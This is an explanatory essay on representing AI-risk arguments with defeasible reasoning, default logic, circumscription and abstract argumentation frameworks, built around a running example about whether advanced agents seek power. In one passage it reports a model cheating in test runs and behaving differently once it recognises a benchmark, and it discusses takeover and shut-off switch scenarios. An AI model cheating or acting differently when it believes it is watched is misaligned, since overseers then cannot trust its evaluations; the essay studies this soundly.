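# Defeasible argumentation frameworks for representing AI risk reasoning

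## Why arguments about AI risk resist deductive form

Defeasible argumentation is the study of arguments that give good reason for a conclusion but can lose their force when new information arrives. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, or presumptive. In an example from the philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a wall looks grey, which makes it reasonable to believe that it is grey. Someone who then learns that the light is dim may have to give up the belief, even though the wall still looks grey.

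The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished the exceptionless deductions of science from everyday reasoning about what holds for the most part. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that unusual circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the facts meet the standard definition of one. Computer scientists came to the same idea through programs that plan actions, which have to presume that most things stay as they are. In the early 1980s several artificial intelligence researchers built formal systems for such presumptions.

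Most arguments about the dangers of advanced AI are defeasible because they are predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prediction rests on the assumption that no unknown factor will interfere with the known ones.

### Grace's basic case and two of its gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) set out what she took to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that AI destroys humanity or takes control of the future from humans), then listed the gaps she saw in it. The argument has three steps. First, if people build AI systems more capable than any human, any given system is likely to be "goal-directed", because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and training may produce it even when developers don't intend it. Second, the outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad for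 humans as an empty universe, because acceptable goals are hard to find and hard to instil, and most goals give an agent some reason to control everything. Third, if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly accumulating resources.

One of the gaps Grace identifies concerns short-term goals. Seizing the world's resources is worthwhile only for an agent that cares a good deal about the distant future. A person absorbed in a timed chess game, for example, should not use the time to gather resources to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so the economic incentive to train AI systems with very long-term goals may be limited. Grace finds it unclear whether training for short-term goals accidentally produces long-term ones.

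Another gap is whether taking over would be worth the effort. Grace wants some good romance in her life, and grants that owning the universe would help if it took no effort, but the effort required makes the plan laughable. Takeover may be much easier for an AI system than for her, but whether it is easier by enough to be the best move is an empirical question about quantities, which the basic case leaves open.

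Neither gap shows that AI systems will be safe. Grace says that some of her gaps can probably be filled, and she concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The gaps weaken the basic case by an unknown amount but refute none of its three steps. A notation for arguments about AI risk should be able to record both facts.

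### What happens when the case is made valid

A deductive version of the argument would have to drop every "likely" and "probably", because the conclusion of a deductively valid argument cannot be false if all the premises are true. One version of the core is: all capable agents seek power; advanced AI systems will be capable agents; therefore advanced AI systems will seek power. This argument is valid, but its first premise is much stronger than anything in the basic case, and a single capable agent that does not seek power refutes it. All the uncertainty of the original inference is now in that premise, and a reader who rejects the premise learns very little about what is wrong with the original argument.

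The premise that all capable agents seek power can be qualified with exceptions, such as when their goals are short-term, the cost is too high, or their training prevents it, but the list of exceptions has no end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws of nature that admit exceptions have the same problem, because deduction would need every relevant condition in the antecedent, and some exceptions are ones that nobody has met or can yet imagine. Grace shows how a counterexample can reveal conditions that an argument relied on without stating. She reruns the basic case with "corporations" in place of AI systems, and it seems to prove that corporations will ruin the world. A defender can answer that corporations consist of humans who rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then needs to mention these things too.

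Weakening "all" to "most" does not help either. "Most capable agents seek power, and this system is a capable agent" does not entail that this system seeks power. Pollock calls this inference a statistical syllogism and classes it as defeasible. One can conclude only that the result is probable, but the probability falls with each step. If three steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the probability that all three hold is about 51%. One can also add a catch-all premise that nothing interferes. The philosopher David Chalmers did something similar when he added "absent defeaters" to his argument about machine intelligence. This makes the argument valid, but everything in dispute then becomes a dispute about whether the catch-all premise is true.

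Sceptics about AI risk face the same difficulty. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three arguments from the popular press, including the claim that the real problem is human frailty. In their formalisation, human frailty is a necessary condition of existential risk from AI, so reducing frailty reduces the risk; there are independent reasons to reduce frailty; and if all that holds, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The argument depends almost entirely on the last conditional, which they describe as open to debate on its face. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk from AI as unfounded speculation. It lists nine premises and marks six of them as implicit. One of the six, that arguments for existential risk are unfounded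 speculation, is very nearly the conclusion.

With these reconstructions, anyone who doubts the frailty argument can see which line to attack, and there is a worked-out policy, natural language deductivism, of writing informal arguments in this way. But deductive form can also hide a fault, because an argument that uses one word in two senses is invalid but can still look valid. Grace suspects that "goal-directed" has two meanings. Markets may favour systems that reliably pursue an assigned objective, while the step to disastrous goals needs systems that take every opportunity to advance an objective, wherever it leads. The weaker meaning makes the step to disastrous goals doubtful, and the stronger meaning makes it doubtful that markets would favour such systems.

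### Defeaters and the three kinds of attack

The underlying reason is that deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that nonmonotonic logics are named for violating this property. In them, a conclusion that follows from what one knows today may not follow from what one knows tomorrow, even if nothing known today turns out to be false. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is monotonic. After the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no further fact about the world could overturn the theorem.

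Pollock distinguishes deductive from defeasible reasoning by what a person must give up to reject a conclusion. Rejecting the conclusion of a deductive argument requires rejecting a premise, but the conclusion of a defeasible argument can be rejected while its premises stand. A biologist who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, for example, must drop that conclusion on seeing a black one, but none of the earlier observations. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock writes that an inconclusive reason creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and he calls a consideration that defeats such a reason a defeater.

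Pollock distinguishes two sorts of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If a biologist says that all swans are white and Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not, his report rebuts the biologist's generalisation. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference and leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If Simon, a reliable friend, warns that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert may still be right by luck, but his report no longer supports his claim. Opposed conclusions rebut each other, whereas undercutting works in only one direction.

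Writers on argumentation commonly add a third form of attack, undermining, which targets a premise. Pollock needs it less because a premise in his diagrams is usually the conclusion of an earlier inference, so attacking the premise means rebutting that conclusion. He treats the remaining premises as given, ideally by perception. Arguments about AI risk rarely trace their premises back that far. They start from contested statements about markets or training methods, so a separate term for attacking premises is useful.

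### A running example

Six short arguments about power-seeking AI are enough to illustrate all three kinds of attack. "Power" here means control over any resources, such as money, computers or influence. A bounded goal is one an agent can fully achieve with limited means.

| | Argument | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | More resources help with almost any goal, so advanced AI agents will presumably seek power. | rebuts D |
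| B | Many advanced agents will have bounded goals and gain little from more resources. | undercuts A |
| C | Commercial pressure favours open-ended, long-term goals. | undermines B |
| D | Developers train against the power-seeking they observe, so agents will presumably not seek power. | rebuts A |
| E | Agents that recognise tests may behave well only in tests. | undercuts D |
| F (added later) | Liability law will make long-term agents unprofitable. | undermines C |

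B condenses Grace's two gaps. It counts as an undercutter because A's premise can still be true if B is. More resources may help a little with almost any goal, as owning the universe would help with romance, and still not be worth pursuing. B also doesn't imply that agents will refrain from seeking power, since an agent with modest goals might seek it on its owner's orders. The classification depends on wording, because if "help" in A meant "help enough to be worth pursuing", B would contradict the premise and so undermine A instead. C attacks B's premise that many agents will have bounded goals, and F attacks C's premise about the direction of commercial pressure.

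E is compatible with D's premise that developers may well train away all the power-seeking they observe, but it is a reason to doubt that what they observe is representative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, in which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. E is also open to defeat. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI-studied models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from E.

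Taken at face value, the first five arguments favour A, because C defeats B, E defeats D, and there is no other objection to the conclusion that agents will seek power. Adding F defeats C, which restores B and leaves A without support. D still fails because E undercuts it. A sensible person would then hold no view on whether advanced agents will seek power, because the incentive argument has failed and the reassurance from training was never sound. It would be a mistake to give up A on the grounds that training now looks trustworthy, even though A should be given up.

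### Four demands on a formalism

A formalism for this kind of reasoning must be able to withdraw a conclusion. Adding F should remove the conclusion "agents will seek power" while keeping A's premise that resources are useful. In a monotonic logic, this happens only if someone deletes a premise by hand, and the deletion does not record the liability law that prompted it.

A representation of AI risk reasoning must show where a dispute lies. Two critics may both reject the conclusion that AI systems will seek power, one because they expect the systems to have bounded goals and the other because they trust developers' training. Market research could settle the matter for the first critic, and better tests could settle it for the second. A tally of reasons for and against power-seeking would not show that difference, and neither would a syllogism with a disputed universal premise.

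A contradiction must not affect unrelated beliefs. A and D support opposite conclusions, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. People do not reason like that. If one reliable witness reports rain and another denies it, Pollock advises withholding belief about the weather, which leaves other beliefs unchanged. Even careful reasoning can produce a contradiction. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is an excellent reason to believe that any given ticket will lose, but one ticket is certain to win.

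The last requirement is that a program can compute the verdict and trace how it was reached. Under Pollock's initial recursive rule, an argument is defeated if an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its inferences, and otherwise it stands. This rule settles the examples of Simon, Herbert and the swans in three steps. It cannot settle the case of the two rain witnesses, because each argument's status depends on the other's, so a formalism needs a definite policy for arguments that attack each other in a circle. For the running example after F, the formalism must return "no conclusion about power-seeking" together with the chain from F through C and B to A, and the separate attack of E on D.

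## Nonmonotonic logics: rules with exceptions

Nonmonotonic logics can make "unless something interferes" part of a rule, whereas deductive logic can include it only as a premise. David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is a convenient test case for these logics because every line already includes such a clause.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His first premise is "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)". His second is "If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters)", and his third makes the same claim about the step from AI+ to AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent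 defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include a nuclear war, a ban, and a decision by AI+ systems not to build successors.

The conclusion that AI++ will arrive still carries the condition that there are no defeaters, so news of a coming war would not remove the conclusion but would mean that its condition fails. Concluding that AI++ will actually arrive requires dropping the condition. Deduction allows this only with the extra premise that there are no defeaters, while default logic allows it whenever nothing known points to a defeater.

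### Default logic

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter designed default logic for reasoning with incomplete information. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default rule has a prerequisite, which must be established, a justification, which only has to be consistent with what one believes, and a conclusion. Let Block+ and Block++ stand for serious obstacles to the steps to AI+ and AI++. If the arrival of AI is taken as a fact, two defaults capture the rest of Chalmers's argument:

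- AI : no Block+ / AI+
- AI+ : no Block++ / AI++

The first line means "given AI, and if it is consistent to assume no obstacle to the next step, conclude AI+".

A default's justification has to be consistent with the entire final set of beliefs, which looks circular. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) explains Reiter's solution, which is to guess the final set and then check the guess. To check it, one discards every default whose justification contradicts the guess, then treats the remaining defaults as ordinary inference rules and derives everything they yield from the facts. If the result is exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension.

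One guess is that AI, AI+ and AI++ are all true, along with everything that follows logically from them. This guess contains no obstacle, so both defaults survive, and from AI they yield AI+ and then AI++, which matches the guess. A guess that contains only AI fails, because both defaults again survive and yield more than it contains. The first guess is the theory's only extension, and it includes AI++.

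If we add Block++ as a fact, perhaps because the AI+ systems have been shown to have no interest in building successors, the second default no longer applies but the first still does. The only extension then contains AI, Block++ and AI+. It contains neither AI++ nor its negation, which is right if obstacles sometimes fail. Someone who thinks this obstacle is sure to work can add a strict rule from Block++ to "no AI++". An obstacle at the earlier step would remove both AI+ and AI++, since the second default requires AI+.

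The theory has no extension if the deadline passes without AI++ and nobody knows of any obstacle. The second default still applies and yields AI++, which contradicts the fact "no AI++", so no consistent guess can pass the check. An inconsistent guess also fails, because it contradicts every justification and so crosses out the rules that produced the inconsistency. The usual repair is to add the conclusion to the justification, so that the second default requires both "no Block++" and "AI++" to be consistent with what one believes. The default then no longer applies when there is direct evidence that AI++ has not arrived.

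### Conflicting defaults and the running example

Arguments A and D from the running example conflict. Written as defaults, A lets a reasoner conclude "agents seek power" from the usefulness of resources, and D lets a reasoner conclude "agents do not seek power" from safety training, each on condition that its conclusion is consistent with what is already accepted. Applying either default blocks the other, so there are two extensions. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them. Here the sceptical reasoner has no view about power-seeking but still believes that resources are useful and that developers train against power-seeking, because the conflict does not affect those beliefs.

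The other arguments then go in as exceptions:

| | Prerequisite | Must be consistent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | resources are useful | agents seek power; goals are not bounded | agents seek power |
| B | none | goals are bounded; no pressure for open-ended goals | goals are bounded |
| C | none | pressure for open-ended goals; no liability law | pressure for open-ended goals |
| D | developers train against power-seeking | agents do not seek power; agents do not recognise tests | agents do not seek power |

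E becomes the fact that agents recognise tests, which disables D. Before the liability law, C applies and blocks B, so A applies and the single extension contains "agents seek power". Adding F as a fact disables C, so B applies and blocks A, while D remains disabled. The new extension contains no conclusion about power-seeking, which matches the verdict a sensible person reached earlier. The rules also show that A failed because of bounded goals, not because anyone came to trust the training.

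The drawback is that each exception is part of the rule it defeats, so a critic with a new kind of objection to A has to rewrite A. Argumentation frameworks represent the attack as a separate object. Default logic is a special case of these frameworks, a result that Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* credits to Phan Minh Dung and others.

An online mapping exercise, *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, shows how easily the number of extensions can change in a real debate. It represents Chalmers's argument as a graph of attacks. When the case for the step from AI+ to AI++ and the objections to it were on an equal footing, the graph had two extensions, one with the step and one with the objections. Adding Chalmers's replies to the objections left only the extension with the step. A further objection, that complexity slows progress, reversed that result,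 and letting this objection and Chalmers's reply attack each other restored the original two extensions. The graph cannot break such a tie, so someone has to find out which of the two opposed claims is better supported.

### Circumscription

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took a different route. Circumscription keeps ordinary implications and gives each an abnormality condition: if there is AI and no Block+, there is AI+; if there is AI+ and no Block++, there is AI++. It then considers only those possible situations in which as few abnormalities hold as the facts permit. For an abnormality predicate P and axioms A(P), the formula is

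A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P],

which means that the axioms hold of P and that no predicate true of strictly fewer things would also satisfy them. The other statements, here AI+ and AI++, must be free to change while P shrinks. Otherwise a situation without AI++ could keep its obstacle simply because the comparison held the absence of AI++ fixed.

For the original two defaults and their circumscriptive counterparts, the results are:

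| Facts | Default logic | Circumscription |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI+, AI++ | AI+, AI++, no obstacles |
| AI, Block++ | AI+ | AI+, no Block+ |
| AI, Block+ | neither AI+ nor AI++ | no Block++; neither AI+ nor AI++ |
| AI, no AI++ | no extension | exactly one obstacle, at an unknown step |

With circumscription, we conclude that there are no obstacles, whereas default logic only requires that this be consistent with what else we believe. The difference matters for a forecast of AI++ because "no war, ban or change of heart will intervene" is a prediction about politics and the motives of machines, and circumscription lets us derive it just because no obstacle has been stated. We can also reason backwards with circumscription, inferring from AI++'s failure to arrive that something must have gone wrong earlier. That is often sensible, but it causes problems when the order of events matters.

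### What "normally" commits a forecaster to

Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor asked which properties any reasonable notion of "normally" should have. System P, which they favour in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, governs statements of the form "if A, normally B". Brewka and colleagues characterise it by six rules. Every condition is a normal consequence of itself. Logically equivalent conditions have the same normal consequences. Whatever follows logically from a normal consequence of a condition is also a normal consequence of that condition. If B and C are both normal consequences of A, so is "B and C". If C is a normal consequence of A and of B, it is also a normal consequence of "A or B". The sixth rule, cautious monotony, replaces the monotonicity that these logics give up. Under this rule, if B and C are both normal consequences of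 A, then C is also a normal consequence of "A and B".

Suppose a forecaster holds that, once AI exists, governments will normally regulate it, and that AI will normally lead to AI++. Cautious monotony then requires that AI with regulation normally leads to AI++, so the forecaster can't name regulation as a defeater. In general, an exception to a rule can't be something the forecaster expects to happen when the rule applies. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's models explain why by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. In this forecaster's ranking, the most normal worlds with AI all contain regulation, so they are also the most normal worlds with AI and regulation, and AI++ occurs in every one of them.

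Under a stronger rule, rational monotony, if AI normally leads to AI++ and does not normally lead to an absence of regulation, then AI with regulation must still normally lead to AI++. Someone who thinks regulation would defeat the prediction must therefore hold that there will normally be no regulation. Brewka and colleagues write that arguably every genuine nonmonotonic inference relation should satisfy this rule. This requirement is demanding for a forecaster who has no idea whether regulation is coming. Chalmers, for example, finds it "far from obvious that there will be defeaters", which is a weaker claim than presuming that there will be none.

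Circumscription satisfies all six rules of P (at least in the propositional case), but default logic does not. David Makinson found a counterexample to cautious monotony, which has a simple AI version. Default logic allows a forecaster to hold two rules that make an odd pair. The first is that AI companies will presumably pause voluntarily. The second is that if there is a pause at all, voluntary or imposed by governments, it is presumably not voluntary. With no facts given, the forecaster can apply only the first rule at the start, and its conclusion blocks the second. Then someone reliable confirms that there will be a pause of one kind or the other, which the forecaster already believed. The forecaster can now apply the second rule first, which gives a second extension where governments impose the pause, so a sceptical reasoner no longer expects a voluntary one.

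The failure of the rule for "or" is more likely to matter in practice. Suppose that misaligned systems presumably cause harm, and that misused systems presumably do too. An investigator who knows only that a system is misaligned or misused can't apply either default, because neither prerequisite is established. Circumscription supports the natural conclusion that the system presumably causes harm.

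### Priorities and two kinds of "not"

Donald Nute's defeasible logic resolves conflicts with priorities between rules. It has strict rules, defeasible rules, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Suppose A and D are defeasible rules with opposite conclusions about whether agents seek power. If neither has priority, the logic yields no conclusion on the question. If A has priority over D, it yields "agents seek power". Such a priority can be hard to defend, because the two sides disagree mostly about whether the incentive argument is stronger than the training argument. Priorities are more useful when one rule is plainly more specific, such as a rule about agents with a shut-off switch compared with a rule about agents in general.

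Nute's defeaters partly suit argument B, because "goals are bounded" can block "agents seek power" without supporting the opposite. But the defeater opposes a conclusion, so it also blocks any other argument for power-seeking unless that argument has priority. One such argument is that models imitate power-seeking people in their training data, and bounded goals are no objection to it. Pollock's undercutting defeaters, by contrast, attack only one inference. Brewka and colleagues count efficiency as an advantage of Nute's logic but note that the logic misses some conclusions that seem intuitively right.

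Answer set programming, a descendant of default logic in which programs such as s(CASP) do the computing, adds a distinction that safety arguments need. It has one negation for "not proved" and another for "proved false". Take two release policies for a model:

- `release :- not dangerous.`
- `release :- -dangerous.`

The first policy permits release if nobody has shown the model to be dangerous, while the second permits it only if somebody has shown that the model is not dangerous. Only the first therefore permits the release of a model that nobody has tested. Using the same "not" for both policies hides this disagreement, which underlies much of the argument about the burden of proof in AI safety.

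A programmer can also link the two negations by a rule that whatever is not proved is false. Databases routinely use this rule. If an airline's database lists no five o'clock flight from Chicago to Dallas, a query for one returns "no". This works because airlines list all their flights, but no one has a complete list of the ways an AI system can fail.

### Events that prevent and reasons to doubt

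Chalmers and Pollock use "defeater" differently. Chalmers's defeaters are events or conditions that prevent an outcome, while Pollock's are reasons against believing something. An unforeseen war may prevent AI++, but until some sign of it appears, the expectation of AI++ is as justified as before. A convincing but false report of a worldwide ban removes that justification even though nothing is preventing AI++.

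In default logic, as in Pollock's account, Block++ disables a rule only when Block++ is in the set of beliefs, so a real obstacle that no one has heard of has no effect. It is therefore safer to enter the report of a ban as the fact and use another default to infer the ban from it. If the report turns out to be unreliable, the ban drops out of the extension and AI++ returns.

The difference also shows that Chalmers's list of defeaters omits diminishing returns, which he classes separately as a "structural obstacle". The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be false. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never exceeds about 21%, far short of the distance from mouse to human. Evidence of such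 diminishing returns would be an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense, although nothing would have been prevented.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for each generation, so it does not describe a series of ever smaller gains. A critic may still deny that each generation can produce a next one with the required gain, but the arithmetic alone is no reason to do so. The exchange is easier to follow if the default has two separate exceptions. One covers events that block the step, where war and politics are relevant. The other covers doubts about proportionality, where the record of what each generation of systems contributes to the next is relevant.

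### Can the clause make the argument irrefutable?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way" in a sceptical account of a talk by Chalmers, published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. On that reading the argument is irrefutable but nearly empty, because its conclusion is only that AI++ will arrive unless something stops it. Chalmers explicitly rejects this reading in his paper because it would make the conclusion "near-trivial". He counts only a failure to use an existing capacity as a defeater, so the argument is wrong if AI++ never arrives because the capacity to build it never existed.

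This helps less than it seems to, because Chalmers takes having a capacity to mean that one will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If centuries passed without AI++, a defender could always suggest that motivation was lacking or circumstances were poor. Chalmers concedes that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry, and that a shortage of resources might count as either. When another critic, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, suggested that humanity may well destroy itself first, Chalmers replied that it was enough to establish the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That position is respectable, but it doesn't provide a forecast that could be scored against what happens.

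Listing a rule's exceptions exposes a failed forecast, provided the rule has no open-ended exception as well. The original second default had only "no Block++" as its justification, so when AI++ failed to arrive and nobody could point to an obstacle, the theory had no extension. This is a defect in a model of everyday belief, but it is useful in a record of a forecast because it shows that the forecast failed. The repaired default also requires AI++ to be consistent with the facts, so the prediction is dropped without any sign of failure. Circumscription makes the failure even easier to excuse, because it implies an obstacle that no one has identified.

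A forecaster could therefore use the repaired rules to decide what to believe from day to day, and also publish a dated version with a closed list of exceptions: war, a ban, and AI+ systems that decline to build successors. The published version would describe the evidence needed to establish each exception. The list will be incomplete, so when an unlisted exception occurs, the forecaster has to add it publicly, and readers can see that it was added after the rule failed.

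### Order and timing: the Yale shooting problem

Some of the claims in Chalmers's argument depend on which event comes first. If the first AI+ system strongly values creating even more intelligent systems, Chalmers thinks a singularity may well be inevitable. If other AI+ systems exist before it, they may be able to control it and prevent the singularity. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* notes that it is hard to analyse claims about hypothetical events whose plausibility depends on sequence and timing. Early nonmonotonic logics handled even very simple sequences of events badly.

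*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) presented the standard example, the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Shooting with a loaded gun kills. All other facts are presumed to persist from one moment to the next unless something abnormal happens, so the programmer doesn't have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. The obvious conclusion is that the person dies.

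Circumscription does not yield the conclusion that the person dies. In the intended story, the only abnormality occurs when the shot kills the person. In another story, the only abnormality is that the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and the person survives. Neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both stories are minimal, and it follows only that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in default logic when they wrote persistence as a default assumption that nothing is abnormal.

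The same problem arises with AI safeguards. Engineers install a shut-off switch on a dangerous model, wait, and press it. Either the switch works and the model stops, or the switch failed during the wait and the model keeps running. A logic that treats both possibilities as equally normal can't support the conclusion that an installed safeguard will work.

The unwanted story comes from reasoning backwards. If we presume that the model keeps running after someone presses the switch, because it was running before, we must conclude that the switch failed during the wait, since a working switch would have stopped the model. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring stories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which rules out a failure during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz changed circumscription so that a user can specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott objected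 that the user then had to know the right answer to choose the axiom that would produce it. According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), which itself takes an argumentation-based approach, Andrew Baker later made circumscription work on the example by adding axioms.

Other solutions prevent the backward inference. In the reasoning program that Pollock describes in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, knowledge of what causes what undercuts the presumption of persistence. Knowing that a shot from a loaded gun is fatal defeats the inference from "alive before the shot" to "alive after it", but nothing defeats the inference that the gun stays loaded. In answer set programming, a rule runs only from its conditions to its conclusion. The rule "A working switch, once pressed, stops the model" therefore can't be used in reverse to show that the switch was broken, and no other rule shows it. *Disjunctive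 Logic Programs with Inheritance* encodes the shooting problem so that the only answer set is the intended story. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Reiter proposed a persistence default as early as 1980, that it remained suspect for years, and that logic programming and fast solvers eventually vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications.

So a program can now reason correctly about a stated sequence of events, but someone still has to state the sequence. For Chalmers's claim about the first AI+ system, that means giving each system a date and stating how long it takes to gain control of the others and whether that control lasts. The presumption that a fact persists also becomes doubtful over long periods. Hanks and McDermott point out that after a wait of several years it would be reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.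 Pollock's program weakens the presumption as time passes, at a rate the programmer chooses. Nobody has good data for choosing that rate for a shut-off switch that engineers last tested five years ago, on a model that has since been retrained several times.

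## Abstract argumentation: which arguments survive attack

In default logic, a critic with a new kind of objection has to rewrite the rule that the objection concerns. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung devised a formalism in which the critic adds an argument and an arrow and leaves everything else as it was. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a pair

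AF = (AR, attacks),

where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. The framework is abstract because the definition leaves out what the arguments consist of. The first five arguments of the running example form this framework:

AR = {A, B, C, D, E}

attacks = {(A, D), (D, A), (B, A), (C, B), (E, D)}

A is the argument from the usefulness of resources, B from bounded goals, C from commercial pressure, D from safety training and E from the recognition of tests. When an argument from liability law, F, comes up later, an analyst adds F to the set of arguments and the pair (F, C) to the set of attacks.

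Prakken (2025) points out in *Computational Argumentation* that new information can only supply counterarguments to an argument, not stop it from being an argument. Every argument therefore stays in the graph, even after it is defeated. A conclusion is withdrawn when another argument defeats the one supporting it, and the graph still shows which argument defeated it.

### Defence and the kinds of extension

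Dung set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A set S defends an argument X if S attacks every argument that attacks X. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the example, {A, C, E} is admissible, but {A} is not, because A defends itself against D but not against B.

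The characteristic function collects everything that a set defends:

Φ(S) = {X : S defends X}

An unattacked argument needs no defence, so Φ(∅) contains exactly the unattacked arguments. Applying Φ again adds the arguments whose attackers are all attacked by unattacked arguments, and so on. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so no step removes an argument. With finitely many arguments, the set eventually stops growing, and this final set is the grounded extension.

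A complete extension is a conflict-free set S with S = Φ(S), so it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

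The same ideas are often easier to follow as labels. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, labels an argument "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in". An argument with neither label is undecided. Grounded semantics labels as few arguments "in" as these rules allow, preferred semantics labels as many "in" as possible, and stable semantics leaves none undecided.

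### The running example, step by step

The table applies Φ to four versions of the example until nothing changes.

| Arguments present | Φ once | Φ twice | Φ three times | Presumption about agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | {C, E} | {A, C, E} | no change | they seek power |
| A to D | {C} | no change | no change | none |
| A to F | {E, F} | {B, E, F} | no change | none |
| A to D, and F | {F} | {B, F} | {B, D, F} | they do not seek power |

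Of the arguments A to E, C and E have no attackers. C defeats B and E defeats D, which leaves A without a surviving attacker. Every argument is now either accepted or defeated, so the grounded extension {A, C, E} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

Without E, the conflict between A and D is unresolved, so the grounded extension shrinks to {C} and there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {C, D}. A credulous reasoner may adopt either view of power-seeking, while a sceptical one accepts only the argument about commercial pressure.

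With all six arguments, F defeats C, which restores B, and B defeats A. E still defeats D. The accepted set is {B, E, F}, which supports neither power-seeking nor its absence. This is the verdict required in the first section. The previous case, the tie, also ends without a presumption, but there A and D are undecided, so a good reason against one would be enough to establish the other. Once F is added, both are out, and A would return only with a reply to B or F, and D only with a reply to E.

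The last row shows that E still matters after F has defeated A. Without E, the liability law would have restored B, and B would have defeated A. D would then have had no attackers left, so an argument about the law would have produced a presumption that training works.

Prakken also describes a game that decides whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. The proponent starts with the argument, and the two players then take turns attacking the previous move. The proponent may not repeat an argument and may attack only arguments that do not attack back. Whoever runs out of moves loses, and the proponent can force a win exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. With A to E, the opponent can answer A with B or D, the proponent replies with C or E, and the opponent has no reply. Once F is available, the opponent can play B, the proponent plays C, the opponent plays F,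 and the proponent has no reply. These moves are a readable explanation of why the incentive argument failed. In a second game, about D, the proponent loses as soon as the opponent plays E.

### Default logic and logic programs as special cases

Dung proved that several older systems can be translated into argumentation frameworks. For a default theory, an argument is any pair (K, k) in which k is a conclusion derivable from the facts and defaults under the consistency assumptions in K. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. Reiter's extensions are then exactly the sets of conclusions of the stable extensions. Logic programs translate in much the same way. Their stable models, which are the basis of answer set programming, match stable extensions. Their well-founded model, which is more cautious and leaves some statements undecided, matches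 the grounded extension. An early version of Pollock's theory also corresponds to grounded semantics if no argument has infinitely many attackers.

These systems therefore differ in what they count as an argument and in which extensions they use, but they share one account of how an argument survives attack. The translation also suggests repairs. For example, a theory containing the default "if it is consistent to assume not-p, conclude p" and the unrelated fact q has no extension in Reiter's logic, so the default blocks even q. Under preferred semantics, the default has no effect and q is still accepted.

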